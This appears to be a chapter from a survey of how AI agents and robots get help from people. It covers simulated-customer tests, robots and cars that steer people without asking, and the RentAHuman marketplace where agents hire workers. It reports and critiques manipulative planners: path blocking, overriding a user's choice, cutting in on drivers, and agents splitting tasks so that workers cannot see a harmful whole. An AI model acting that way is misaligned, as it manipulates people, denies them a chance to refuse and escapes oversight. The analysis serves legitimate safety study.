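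The simulated customers were easier to deal with. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, simulated customers politely changed the subject, while people were more likely to complain. The agent appeared to perform better with most general-purpose models than with people. It appeared to perform worse with four models designed to imitate people, but the researchers attributed this to those models' trouble following the instructions.

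On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told simulated customers to behave more like people, using what they had learned from the participants. Some of the simulated customers' habits became more realistic, but their overall match with people got worse.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They chose 18 shop tasks of varying difficulty and tested them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

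Part of this pattern is due to chance. The researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 15% would fail all five runs 44% of the time. Some tasks in the hardest group were therefore probably easier than they looked. An average would also hide most of the mismatch, because the errors largely cancel out. Across the 18 tasks, the simulated success rate is 50% by design, and the rate with Americans was 45.2%.

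People also differ from one another in ways that a single simulated customer cannot reproduce. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second rate comes from only 22 participants.

The reasons for failure also changed. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent for 48.9% of failures and the customer for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. Tests with simulated customers may therefore miss many of the misunderstandings that occur in practice. But blaming the customer is a judgement about responsibility, and if many people misread the same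 instruction, the agent should probably have worded it differently, as the work on the furniture robots assumed.

### What is missing from the phone tasks

Neither study covered the telecom tasks, and none of the participants had to operate a device. The simulated phone customer does follow its script more closely than the ones in the shop and airline tasks. Barres and colleagues found errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline ones. They attribute the difference to the tools, which limit what the customer can do and show the true state of the phone in plain words.

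But a simulated customer could follow every instruction and still not behave like a real person. *UserProxyBench* scores simulated users only on whether they keep to their instructions, and found a violation in nearly a quarter of successful runs. A simulated customer turns off airplane mode by calling the right function, whereas a person may open the wrong menu, misread an icon, or say "done" just to end the call.

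These slips add up over a long repair. A customer who carried out each instruction correctly 95% of the time would get six in a row right only 74% of the time. The furniture robots would notice a slip because they could see whether the part was in place. A phone agent has to ask the customer to check, then rely on the answer.

The telecom score depends only on whether the phone works at the end, so it doesn't penalize extra checks. An agent that has the customer restart the phone five times before finding the fault scores the same as one that finds it immediately. The customer benefits from the repair, unlike an office worker called away to ride in a lift with a robot, but a real customer can still lose patience and hang up.

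Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. For phone support, researchers could hand participants phones with the wrong settings and run the same tasks with the agent in control of everything. They would need to record which instructions participants got wrong, when participants gave up, and how many phones worked at the end.

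## Robots that get people to act without asking them

A telephone support agent has to ask in words, because the customer is holding the phone. A robot that shares a building with people can also change something in the building so that a person's own next action does what the robot needs. This is a form of steering, or choosing actions or words for their effect on what a person will do, whether or not the person has been asked.

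In *Getting Help Without Asking*, Buckingham and Scheutz (2017) considered a robot that cannot take some action its goal requires and recruits a human "without explicit communication". They call this stigmergic planning. Stigmergy is coordination through changes to a shared environment, as when ants follow each other's scent trails.

### Blocking a path to get a door opened

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One needs to enter the left side but has no key to the door. If this searcher blocks the second searcher's path to the right, the second will have to go through the locked door, and the first can then get in too. Neither has to say anything, but the second searcher takes a less efficient route without knowing why.

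A planner can find ways to get a person to help without being asked if it has a model of the person's goal and possible actions. For each action the robot could take, the planner predicts the person's easiest plan for reaching that goal from the resulting state and checks whether the plan would also create the condition the robot needs.

Suppose the armless delivery robot is outside room 2 again, and a colleague with a key is on the way there. The colleague can take a short staircase at a cost of 10 or go through the door at a cost of 14. If the robot does nothing, the colleague takes the stairs and the door stays shut. If the robot parks at the foot of the stairs, at a cost of 2, the colleague's lowest-cost plan is to open the door, and the robot can follow at a cost of 3, for a total of 5. Asking the colleague to open the door would instead cost the robot h for the help plus 3 to follow.

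| Robot's plan | Cost if only requests carry the help price | Cost if every diverted human act carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the colleague to open the door | h + 3 | h + 3 |
| Park at the foot of the stairs | 5 | h + 5 |

In the middle column, blocking the stairs has a lower penalty than asking when h is above 2. Designers raise the penalty for asking to protect people from interruptions, but if the planner can also get help silently, a higher penalty makes it more likely to do so. Applying the same penalty to every human action the robot diverts removes this incentive. A robot could still wait by a lift, without a penalty, for someone who was about to press the button anyway, because that person's behaviour does not change.

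Existing designs often penalize only the request. In *Adaptive Symbiotic Collaboration for Targeted Complex Manipulation Tasks*, Silva, Melo and Veloso (2016) programmed a robot that can ask its user to move a cup closer before it pours a drink. Each spoken instruction carries a penalty for the burden on the user, with no penalty for staying silent. The robot asks only when the expected improvement outweighs the penalty. If it could also stop short and wait for the user to move the cup unprompted, the formula would include no penalty for that help.

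The same technique can benefit the person. In *Planning for Serendipity* (Chakraborti, Briggs and colleagues, 2015), a robot makes plans that are useful to a teammate who isn't expecting help. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017), a robot has a medical kit that its human partner needs, so it leaves the kit in a hallway the partner will pass through and tells the partner it is there.

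Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online what they thought of the blocked-path tactic. One group imagined using it on a human teammate, another judged a robot that used it on a human, and a third imagined using it on a robot. Opinions were mixed in the first group, more favourable in the second and about 60% positive in the third. Support fell when participants were told that the teammate would find out.

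No group imagined being the person whose path was blocked, which is the view that matters most for a robot in an office. It is also unclear what the participants were rating, because the printed question was whether it is fine "to provide this untrue information", and someone who blocks a path hasn't provided any information.

### Learning who will give way

A robot that works with the same person for several minutes can learn how readily that person gives way. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) studied a robot arm that a person guides with a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. They assumed that the robot knows which bottle to take first, for example because the other is too heavy.

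The robot estimates two things that it can't observe. One is the bottle the person currently wants. The other is the person's adaptability, α. If the robot appears to be heading for the bottle the person doesn't want, the model says that the person

- switches to the robot's bottle with probability α
- keeps to their own choice with probability 1 − α.

A person with α = 0 never gives way, and one with α = 1 always does. The researchers allowed five values of α and assumed that each person's value stays fixed during the task. They also assumed that people react only to the robot's latest move.

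Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to all five values and probability 1 to the person wanting the left bottle. It moves right, and the person pushes the joystick left again. The robot multiplies the probability of each value α by 1 − α, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the person had given way, it would have multiplied by α instead.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
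|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Person insists once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Person insists twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Person gives way at once | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

This assumes that the joystick always shows what the person wants. If people push it the wrong way 10% of the time, insisting once lowers the average only to 0.30, because the person may have switched and then pushed the wrong way by mistake.

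The robot earns 11 for reaching the bottle it considers better and 10 for reaching the other. It loses 0.32 for each step on which it and the person seem to be pursuing different bottles. A disagreement lasts 1/α steps on average, so the robot loses an average of 0.32/α by insisting. The better bottle earns it only 1 more, so a robot that knew α would gain by insisting when α is above 0.32, ignoring discounting and the end of the task. The actual robot has to learn α as it goes, which makes the calculation harder.

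Without the penalty, the robot would always go for its own choice, because the person can't block it with a joystick. Only the robot's actions move the arm. When two partners carry a table, by contrast, either can stop it from moving by pulling in the opposite direction.

Even with the penalty, the robot sometimes overrode simulated users who never gave way. These users might start by moving straight ahead, which revealed nothing about their choice, and by the time the robot identified them as stubborn, it was already close to its preferred bottle. Three more steps of disagreement would add a penalty of 0.96, slightly less than the extra reward of 1.

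### What happened with real users

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested three versions of the robot on 51 people, each of whom used one version for three trials. One version always went for the bottle the researchers had labelled as better. Another followed the person's preference. The third used the model of α to decide when to insist.

Of the 16 people who worked with the third version, 12 guided the robot at least once to the bottle they had not originally chosen, and 9 did so on the last trial. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed their preference ever changed bottles. The third version scored significantly higher on performance than the robot that followed people's preferences, and significantly lower than the one that ignored them.

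People rated their trust in the third version at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than their trust in the robot that ignored them. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the robot that followed people, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups this small.

The study shows that a robot can get people to change what they ask for, but its performance result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers asked each participant which bottle they wanted first, then labelled the other one as better. The participants had no reason to prefer it, so a higher score means only that more people ended up with the bottle they hadn't chosen.

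The trust comparison has a different problem. The researchers told people using the two adaptive versions that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They did not give this warning to the people whose robot ignored them, who may have trusted it less because its behaviour surprised them.

People who give way easily gain the most from the robot's insistence if the robot is right, and lose the most if it is wrong. When it is wrong, stubborn people usually still get what they wanted.

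### Cars that plan for other drivers' reactions

In the bottle task, the person knows they are working with a robot and can push back with the joystick, but drivers on a public road have not agreed to work with the car in the next lane. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that plans for its effect on those drivers. It merges in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocks two lanes to make them move into a third, or backs up slightly at a junction so that they go first. These manoeuvres emerged from the car's search for the best plan, and the researchers did not program any of them as signals.

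Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the calculation behind the car. Let r be a sequence of robot actions and p a sequence of actions by the person. R_robot and R_person are the total rewards that each receives. The planner first predicts the person's best response to each r:

p*(r) = the p that maximises R_person(r, p)

It then chooses

r* = the r that maximises R_robot(r, p*(r))

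The car learns R_person in advance from how people drive, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. R_person appears only in the first line, so the planner uses the driver's interests to predict the response but gives them no weight when it chooses among the car's actions.

Here is an example with invented rewards:

| Car's action | Driver's best response | Car's reward | Driver's reward |
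|---|---|---|---|
| Merge just in front | Brake hard | 10 | −4 |
| Merge in front with a larger gap | Keep speed | 8 | 0 |
| Merge behind | Keep speed | 6 | 0 |

The car merges just in front because its own total doesn't include the driver's −4. If the designers added the driver's reward with weight w, that merge would be worth 10 − 4w, and the car would leave the larger gap once w exceeded 0.5. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) simulates both kinds of car. The "selfish" car merges into a small gap or turns left across the human driver's path, so the driver has to brake, while the "courteous" car leaves more room or waits, so the driver can keep their speed.

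Dragan reports that in a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward when it planned for people's reactions than when it treated them as obstacles. That reward is the car's own, so we can't tell from this result whether the other drivers were better or worse off.

The advantage may also fade as drivers get used to the car. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) reports experiments in which people passed a car designed to influence them significantly more often by the end than at the beginning. This happened on a highway and at an intersection but not at a roundabout, where people had rarely yielded even at the start.

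*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner designed to prevent this loss of influence. The planner assumes that each of the robot's actions changes both the person's immediate response and the strategy they will use later. During the interaction, it updates its estimates of how the person adapts. In user studies with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people in a driving simulator, robots using this approach influenced people more effectively over more than 25 interactions than robots using earlier methods.

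The researchers want robots to regulate their influence, and warn that cars which keep cutting in could make human drivers more aggressive. A planner that anticipates this change can avoid causing it. However, drivers also protect themselves from a pushy car by learning to ignore or outmanoeuvre it, and a planner that adapts to these drivers weakens that protection.

### How steering arises without any intention

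The planners that block a path or cut in front of a driver need only a model of how people respond and an objective that depends on the response. They have no goal of controlling people, but they pick the option whose predicted response best serves their own task, whether or not that response is good for the person. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which aims to make road use more efficient, notes that optimising a car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" a human driver.

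Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that a robot can manipulate people without malicious intent and without misunderstanding anyone's values. In their example of a building search, both teammates want to find victims, but the robot may have more information or computing power. Sagheb and colleagues define influence as behaviour that changes what the human does in a way that improves the robot's performance. This definition covers influence that benefits the human as well as influence that harms them.

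A robot with a more accurate model of people can steer them more effectively, so better prediction alone does not solve the problem. A robot that predicted people badly would have to ask them or stay out of their way.

Steering also gives people no chance to refuse. When a robot asks a colleague to open a door, the colleague can say no, and the robot learns that they object. A colleague who finds the stairs blocked doesn't know that the robot is trying to influence them. If they squeeze past, the planner records only a wrong prediction. In the bottle task, a person who keeps pushing left lowers the robot's estimate of α, but the robot's values for the bottles stay at 11 for the right and 10 for the left.

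Dragan describes a benign use of almost the same calculation. When people take a mug from a robot, they tend to choose the grip that is most comfortable at that moment, even if they will have to twist their arm to put the mug on a shelf. The robot predicts this and holds the mug so that the most comfortable grip also lets them reach the shelf without twisting. Unlike the car that cuts in, which maximises only its own reward, the robot steers the person to maximise that person's comfort.

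### Making the agent's objective the person's own

Some researchers propose building this difference into the agent. In an assistance game, the agent's objective is whatever the person wants, but the agent has to learn what that is from the person's behaviour. Dragan argues for robots of this kind because people are bad at writing down what they want.

Suppose the robot in the bottle example starts out thinking it equally likely that the person values the left bottle at 1 more than the right, or the right at 1 more than the left. Dragan's model treats people as approximately rational, so the probability of each choice is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Someone who prefers the left bottle pushes left with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and someone who prefers the right one pushes left 27% of the time. After one push to the left, the robot is 73% sure that the person prefers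 the left bottle, and after two it is 88% sure. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot would take the same two pushes as evidence that the person is stubborn.

An agent in an assistance game can also have a reason to accept being stopped. Suppose a plan would be worth 5 to the person with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. If the agent always goes ahead, the expected value is 1. If the agent lets the person stop it, and the person always knows whether the plan is good, the expected value rises to 3, because the person stops a bad plan and gets 0 instead of −5.

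This protection depends on the agent's model of the person. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, letting them decide is worth 3 − 5q. When q is above 0.4, the agent expects to do better by ignoring them. An agent that wrongly believed people were careless would therefore override them because it calculated that doing so was better for them.

An agent can also misinterpret behaviour in other ways. If it assumed that people plan ahead, it might see someone twist their arm to put down a mug and conclude that they like twisting their arm. The agent may also have caused the behaviour it is learning from. If it observed only the last trial of the bottle study, it could conclude that the nine people who switched preferred the second bottle, although most had changed their minds because of the robot.

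Inferring the objective perfectly does not protect people outside the game. Dragan points out that a car has the same objective as its passenger but not as other drivers. If the passenger is in a hurry, the car could merge just in front of someone and make them brake. The colleague at the blocked stairs is in the same position if the robot works for whoever ordered the parcel.

Counting everyone's interests means deciding how much weight each person gets, which can't be determined from people's behaviour. Chakraborti and Kambhampati raise this difficulty and add that a commercial product may also be built to maximise its maker's profit. In practice, a planner may also miss some of its effects on people. In *Maximizing Road Capacity*, each autonomous car accounts for its influence on a single human driver and treats the actions of all the others as fixed. If that driver brakes and the one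 behind has to brake too, the planner doesn't predict the second reaction.

The agent may also be able to change what the person wants. Suppose a resident values a parcel at 10 if it comes to their desk and 4 if it goes to a shelf in the lobby. Subtracting 5 for the trip to the desk and 1 for the trip to the shelf leaves the desk ahead, 5 to 3. After a month of late desk deliveries, the resident might come to prefer the shelf and value it at 9. An agent judged by the resident's preferences at the end of the month would get 8 for using the shelf, more than the 5 it could get under the original preferences. By those original preferences, using the shelf is still worth only 3.

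Judging the agent by the resident's original preferences would remove its incentive to change them, but the agent would keep going to the desk even if the resident had changed their mind for good reasons. Sagheb and colleagues cite a proposal by Carroll and others for modelling AI systems that can influence a user's reward function during an interaction. Such a model can represent the change in preferences, but designers would still have to decide which preferences should count.

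### When steering is reasonable

People influence one another's actions all the time. When a driver who wants to change lanes starts nudging into the gap, the cars behind slow down, as *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* points out. A car that treats people as obstacles to avoid may never merge on a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. A car can also help other drivers by influencing them. When it backs up at a junction, the other driver can go first and no longer has to guess what the car will do.

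In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues had their car use small movements to learn about other drivers. It inches forward at an intersection to test whether another driver will let it through. This is closer to a request than cutting in, because the other driver can answer by stopping or driving on.

The robot's goal may also be better for both the robot and the person. Nikolaidis and colleagues give the examples of a user who guides the robot's arm towards an unstable grasp, and one who stacks a heavy item on a fragile one. Either user would probably be glad if the robot resisted. The bottle study didn't test this, because neither bottle was really better.

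A robot that has calculated the best joint plan may still do better by adapting to what the person does. Dragan describes an experiment in which 234 people solved route puzzles together with a robot. The robot either stuck to the best joint plan it had calculated at the start or replanned each time the person reached a target. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned, and participants preferred this, especially at the beginning.

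The comparison with human drivers also has limits. A person who cuts in affects a few other drivers on each journey, while a company can install the same planner in every car it runs. If that planner learns that people brake for a close merge, drivers all over a city will face close merges. Each merge might delay a driver by only a second or two, too little for anyone to complain about.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare robots that mislead people for the people's own good with doctors who withhold bad news. They note that both doctors and patients have become less supportive of withholding it. Patients also know that their relationship with the doctor is unequal and expect to regain their independence when treatment ends, but people who work with machines generally have no such understanding.

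One way to judge a plan is to ask whether it would still work if the robot announced it. Backing up a car at a junction or holding a mug at a convenient angle works just as well when the other person knows the reason. A colleague who knew why the robot was parked at the foot of the stairs might tell it to move, or might open the door, in which case the robot could have asked.

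## An online market where software agents hire people

A software agent can offer strangers money for help, although it has no body and cannot wait for them at a staircase or lift. RentAHuman, a website that the developers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026, lets agents do this. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes early offers, including holding a sign in a crowded place ($100), photographing things that an AI might find confusing ($5), and collecting a registered package from a post office.

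### One hire, step by step

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes a listing from the site's second week. Someone was to meet a man named David at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 and hand him a cold Pepsi. The text refers to David as "my human", and the account that posted it used the name Clawdia. A hire like this has six steps:

1. **Search.** The agent connects to RentAHuman through its API, a set of commands that other programs can call, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language-model programs to use outside tools. It can then search workers' profiles by place, skill and price.
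2. **Offer.** The agent books a worker directly or posts a listing, which states the task, the price for each worker and the number of places.
3. **Acceptance.** Workers apply, and the agent or its user chooses among them.
4. **Escrow.** RentAHuman holds the payment while the worker does the job.
5. **Proof.** The worker uploads evidence, such as photographs or location data.
6. **Payment.** The buyer approves the proof, and the site releases the money.

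It is unclear how much a person has to do in the last step, payment. According to SDP Noticias' *¿Qué es RentAHuman y cómo funciona la plataforma de IA?*, the agent verifies the work and then pays automatically, often in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. RentAHuman, on its page *Hire humans for any task*, tells buyers to review the evidence before they release the money. Both accounts can be true if the buyer is an agent that reviews the evidence itself.

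### A price and a proof instead of a helper model

A market supplies much of the information that the office robots had to estimate.

| What the agent needs to know | Office robots | RentAHuman |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone available? | Past replies, or sensors in the building | Applications |
| Are they willing? | A model of how busy and helpful each person is | They apply at the stated price |
| Are they able? | An assumed or learned success rate | Profile, listed skills, identity badge |
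| Did they do it? | The robot looks, or someone tells it | The worker's proof |

Unlike a human action in the São Paulo planners, a hire requires money and a worker who accepts the task, and it can fail. The worker is paid if the agent accepts proof that the task was done. Otherwise, the task remains undone. Accepted proof is evidence that the task was done, but does not guarantee it.

Suppose workers do a $25 job properly 80% of the time, send convincing but false evidence 10% of the time, and fail obviously the other 10%. The buyer pays in 90% of cases, so each completed job costs about $28. The bigger problem is that one in nine accepted proofs is false, and the agent will plan its next step as if the job were done. Even a genuine photograph of someone holding a sign doesn't show that they held it for two hours.

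Prices weaken the planners' incentive to have a person do the entire job, because workers can charge more for a bigger task. If opening a door costs $5, delivering the parcel costs $20 and the robot's three steps cost $3, the robot should pay for the door and deliver the parcel itself, for a total of $8. Clawdia still asked a person to do the entire job, but it has no body and so had few other ways to get someone a drink.

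Workers also see and receive the price offered for their help, and they can refuse it if it is too low. A request is therefore less of a burden on the helper, at least for workers who get hired and paid.

### Who posts the tasks

RentAHuman presents itself as a place where AI agents hire people, but its listings give conflicting evidence about how often this happens. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. The prefix of each poster's identifier showed how the listing had reached the site. 47 listings came through MCP and 52 through API keys, a total of 99 (32.7%). The other 204 came through the ordinary web page.

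A later count by Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, gives a much lower share for agents, about 9%. Of the 779 listings he analysed, 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other" (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*, El País).

The two analyses cover different sets of listings and measure different things. Mehta and Deshkumar recorded how each listing arrived, while YeckehZaare recorded its label, which the user or the platform sets. In Mehta and Deshkumar's data, 300 of the 303 labels were "human", two were "other" and one was "founder". All 99 labels on the listings that came through MCP or the API were "human", so counting agents by label in February would have given zero.

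Neither measure shows who decided to hire someone, as a few possible cases make clear.

| What happened | Route | Label | Did an agent decide to hire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person fills in the web form | Web | Human | No |
| A person's script posts 20 tasks the person wrote | API | Probably human | No |
| A person tells an assistant to post a task | MCP | Either | No |
| An assistant finds that it needs a photograph and posts a task unprompted | MCP | Either | Yes |
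| An agent does the same by operating a web browser | Web | Either | Yes |

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. The median gap was 4 minutes for all listings posted through MCP or the API, compared with 34 minutes for those posted on the web. Some posters reused near-identical titles, and some told workers to send results to addresses that software could read directly.

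These patterns are good evidence of automation, but a simple script with a list of prepared tasks would also produce them. Some of the return addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so a worker who followed such a link would have sent the result to their own machine. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the address as a sign of a closed loop between software and workers, but it could equally come from an unfinished test.

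Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reserve "autonomy" for sustained control in which a system selects and revises its actions under delegated authority. They warn that giving a system more ways to act does not show that it has such control. To find autonomy on RentAHuman, a researcher would need the agents' own records, because the public listings don't show whether the user asked for a hire, who set the price, or what the agent did when a worker failed.

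The closest candidates in the February data are Clawdia and an account named "Cursor Agent", which posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar say they cannot rule out a person behind either. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote "I need a body", which a person could have typed as a joke.

Liteplo's account is more modest than the site's slogans. He told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents, and that the site can tell humans from agents because users identify themselves. YeckehZaare objects that the public data provide no way to check what users declare. In CNews' *«Les robots ont besoin de votre corps»* (2026), Chris Benner, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, calls the idea of AI bosses largely a fantasy, because agents follow their owners' instructions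 and the owners pay.

### Sign-ups and completed work

RentAHuman attracted workers much faster than it attracted jobs for them. According to Liteplo, it had 10,000 users within 48 hours, and it reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Its home page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't show how many jobs have been completed.

The 303 listings in February had places for 12,049 workers, because a single poster could ask hundreds of people to do the same thing. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures for how many of these places workers had filled. Their text suggests 295, or 2.4%, but one of their tables gives 0.8%. Even at the higher figure, there was one filled place for roughly every 1,800 registered workers, and there were at least 100 applications for each filled place.

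Posters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters were getting work without paying for it. One of the two tested this by applying for a listing that paid people to follow an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot with his application, but the poster never accepted the application or paid him. One trial cannot show how common this is, and a poster might also close a listing after finding help elsewhere. But the trial does show that escrow protects workers only after the poster has accepted them.

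Other early users had similar results. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. An AI engineer in Denver with one of the most viewed profiles told Business Insider that he had mostly received spam-like messages, according to CNews.

The company's early revenue isn't clear evidence of completed tasks either. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, reports Liteplo's claim of $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. But the marketplace also sells workers a certified account for $10 a month, so 2,000 subscriptions could account for all of that revenue without anyone completing a task.

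Some people have been hired and paid. Pérez Colomé describes a worker in Porto who received €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes, with no reason given. In Budapest, somebody earned $70 for holding up a sign for two hours. It said "An AI hired me for this job", but Peter Weiler, an artist trying out the site, had posted the job.

This example supports the view that the market is mostly publicity. The Decoder wrote at launch that the site was "probably just a gimmick". CNews found jokes, advertisements and spam among the listings, and only a few dozen new listings in a week after the initial excitement had passed. Liteplo replies that the jobs are basic because the company is concentrating on tasks anyone can do, and that people also post skilled work such as photography and security audits. On Y Combinator's site, he says his longer-term aim is for agents to "allocate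 and orchestrate global labor".

The evidence so far supports the sceptics who doubt that agents are giving people much work. But the completed jobs show that a stranger will carry out an unexplained instruction for a few euros, and the software to send such instructions already exists. The safety concerns depend more on those two facts than on the number of listings.

### What an agent gains by hiring someone

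Hiring people gives an agent a physical presence. Krook points out that it can have a worker drive a car, move objects, meet people or check whether food smells bad. The office robots could also get physical help, but only from people close enough to hear them.

A worker also has a legal identity, with a name, a telephone number, identity papers and perhaps a bank account, and can sign a document or attend a meeting as somebody's representative. Many online services ask for such things to keep automated programs out. When a program pays a person to pass the check, the service's bot-detection software has no bot to detect, because a real person has passed the check honestly.

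Parts of this market have existed for years. Some businesses pay workers to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. Mehta and Deshkumar also cite earlier research that found abusive work in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site for hiring people online. Krook notes that an agent with a user's card details and login could also hire someone through Fiverr or Upwork. RentAHuman makes hiring easier because an agent can search, hire and pay through one public service designed for programs.

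The other concern is that an agent can divide a task so finely that no worker understands it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer in Iran, imagines a user who wants to know another person's daily movements. The user's agent asks several workers to each record one ordinary fact about a place. No worker follows anyone, and only the agent and the user see the facts together.

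In the earlier cases, the helper's chance to refuse was an important protection. A colleague who presses a lift button can see the robot and has a fair idea of what it is doing. A worker who sees only one piece of a larger task can still refuse, but has no good reason to. Suppose that one in every 1,000 requests to photograph a building is part of a plan to harm someone. A worker who sees only the request can't tell whether it is the harmful one, and refusing every such job would mean turning down 999 harmless ones to stop one harmful one. The agent doesn't need to lie to get the worker's help, although it could also lie about the purpose.

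Many human criminals have split up tasks in the same way. An agent can do it faster, because it can write hundreds of small listings in the time a person takes to write an email. It can also split a task without intending to hide it. Small, exact jobs are easier to describe, price and check, so a planner that looks only for the cheapest reliable plan may accidentally leave every worker unaware of the overall task.

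### Harmful listings and proposed safeguards

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 listings and marked those that raised a security concern. Their initial judgements agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 out of 1). They then sorted the marked listings into six categories.

| Category, in general terms | Listings |
|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information about places, organisations or people | 12 |
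| Opening accounts for someone else's use | 8 |
| Artificial engagement on social media | 5 |
| Exploiting referral bonuses | 5 |
| Standing in for another person professionally | 4 |
| Getting around login checks | 1 |

The categories add up to 35 listings, or 12% of the total, but a later part of the paper gives 51, or 17%, without explaining the difference. Some listings are also less sinister than their category suggests. Seven of the 12 in the largest category came from a system that had workers phone a public library, and in the paper's example the only question is about opening hours. Another was Clawdia's request for a Pepsi that, according to the listing, was for the poster's user. Mehta and Deshkumar rightly point out that the same method could serve a worse purpose, but that makes these listings evidence that harm is possible, not that it occurred.

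Other listings are harder to excuse, such as a task to find and approach a named person. Some of the worst were posted through the web page, including the most explicit offer to pay someone to impersonate another person in job interviews. Mehta and Deshkumar report direct evidence that people used the site for abuse, only suggestive evidence that agents acted beyond their users' wishes, and no evidence that outsiders hijacked an agent to post tasks.

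The researchers tested seven simple screening rules, which look for features such as requests to open accounts, contact outside the platform, or many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the researchers had already judged to be a concern. This probably overstates how well the rules would work in general, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the listings and tested them on those same listings from February. The rules may work less well on later listings, and someone could avoid several of them by rewording a request.

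The other safeguards they propose include:

- limits on how fast one account can post
- a person's approval for listings that are risky because of their category, price or number of places
- accurate labels that tell workers whether software posted a task, and by which route
- warnings to workers about risky kinds of task
- escrow that a buyer cannot cancel after the application stage without paying
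- rules in the agent's own software that require its user's consent before it hires anyone for a high-risk task.

Most of these would protect workers as well as the public. But screening listings one at a time cannot catch a harmful plan if each listing is harmless on its own. The platform would have to compare listings, for example by checking whether several jobs concern the same person or address. Even that would fail if the agent used several accounts or spread the work over several sites. Consent on the agent's side could work better here, because only the user's software contains the whole plan. It would not help when the user has bad intentions.

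### Who is responsible

A person who knowingly uses the site to recruit someone for a crime raises no new legal problem. If the labels are roughly right, most of the listings are of this kind. It is harder to decide who is responsible when an agent is given a lawful goal and posts an unlawful task that its user neither wrote nor expected.

Krook analyses this case through the UK law on accessories, people who help or encourage someone else's crime. The prosecution must show that the accessory gave help or encouragement and meant to do so. Very little encouragement is enough: in *R v Gianetto*, a court said that replying "oh goody" to a man who says he will kill his wife would suffice. An agent that hired someone for a crime would easily meet the requirement of help or encouragement, but it has no mind in the legal sense, so it can't meet the requirement of intent. It also isn't a legal person,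 so a court couldn't convict it.

The worker may not be guilty either. Under the innocent agent principle, the law treats a person who commits a criminal act without knowing what makes it criminal as an instrument, and holds whoever used them responsible. If software used them, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by machines that their makers could neither predict nor control.

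His remedy is to hold the people around the agent responsible, partly through strict liability, which requires no proof of intent.

| Party | Why blame is difficult | What the 2026 papers propose |
|---|---|---|
| User | May not have foreseen the task | Liability for knowingly getting round an agent's safeguards, and strict liability for risks that are common knowledge |
| Agent developer | Cannot predict each action | Strict liability for public harm and systemic risks, and duties of corporate governance |
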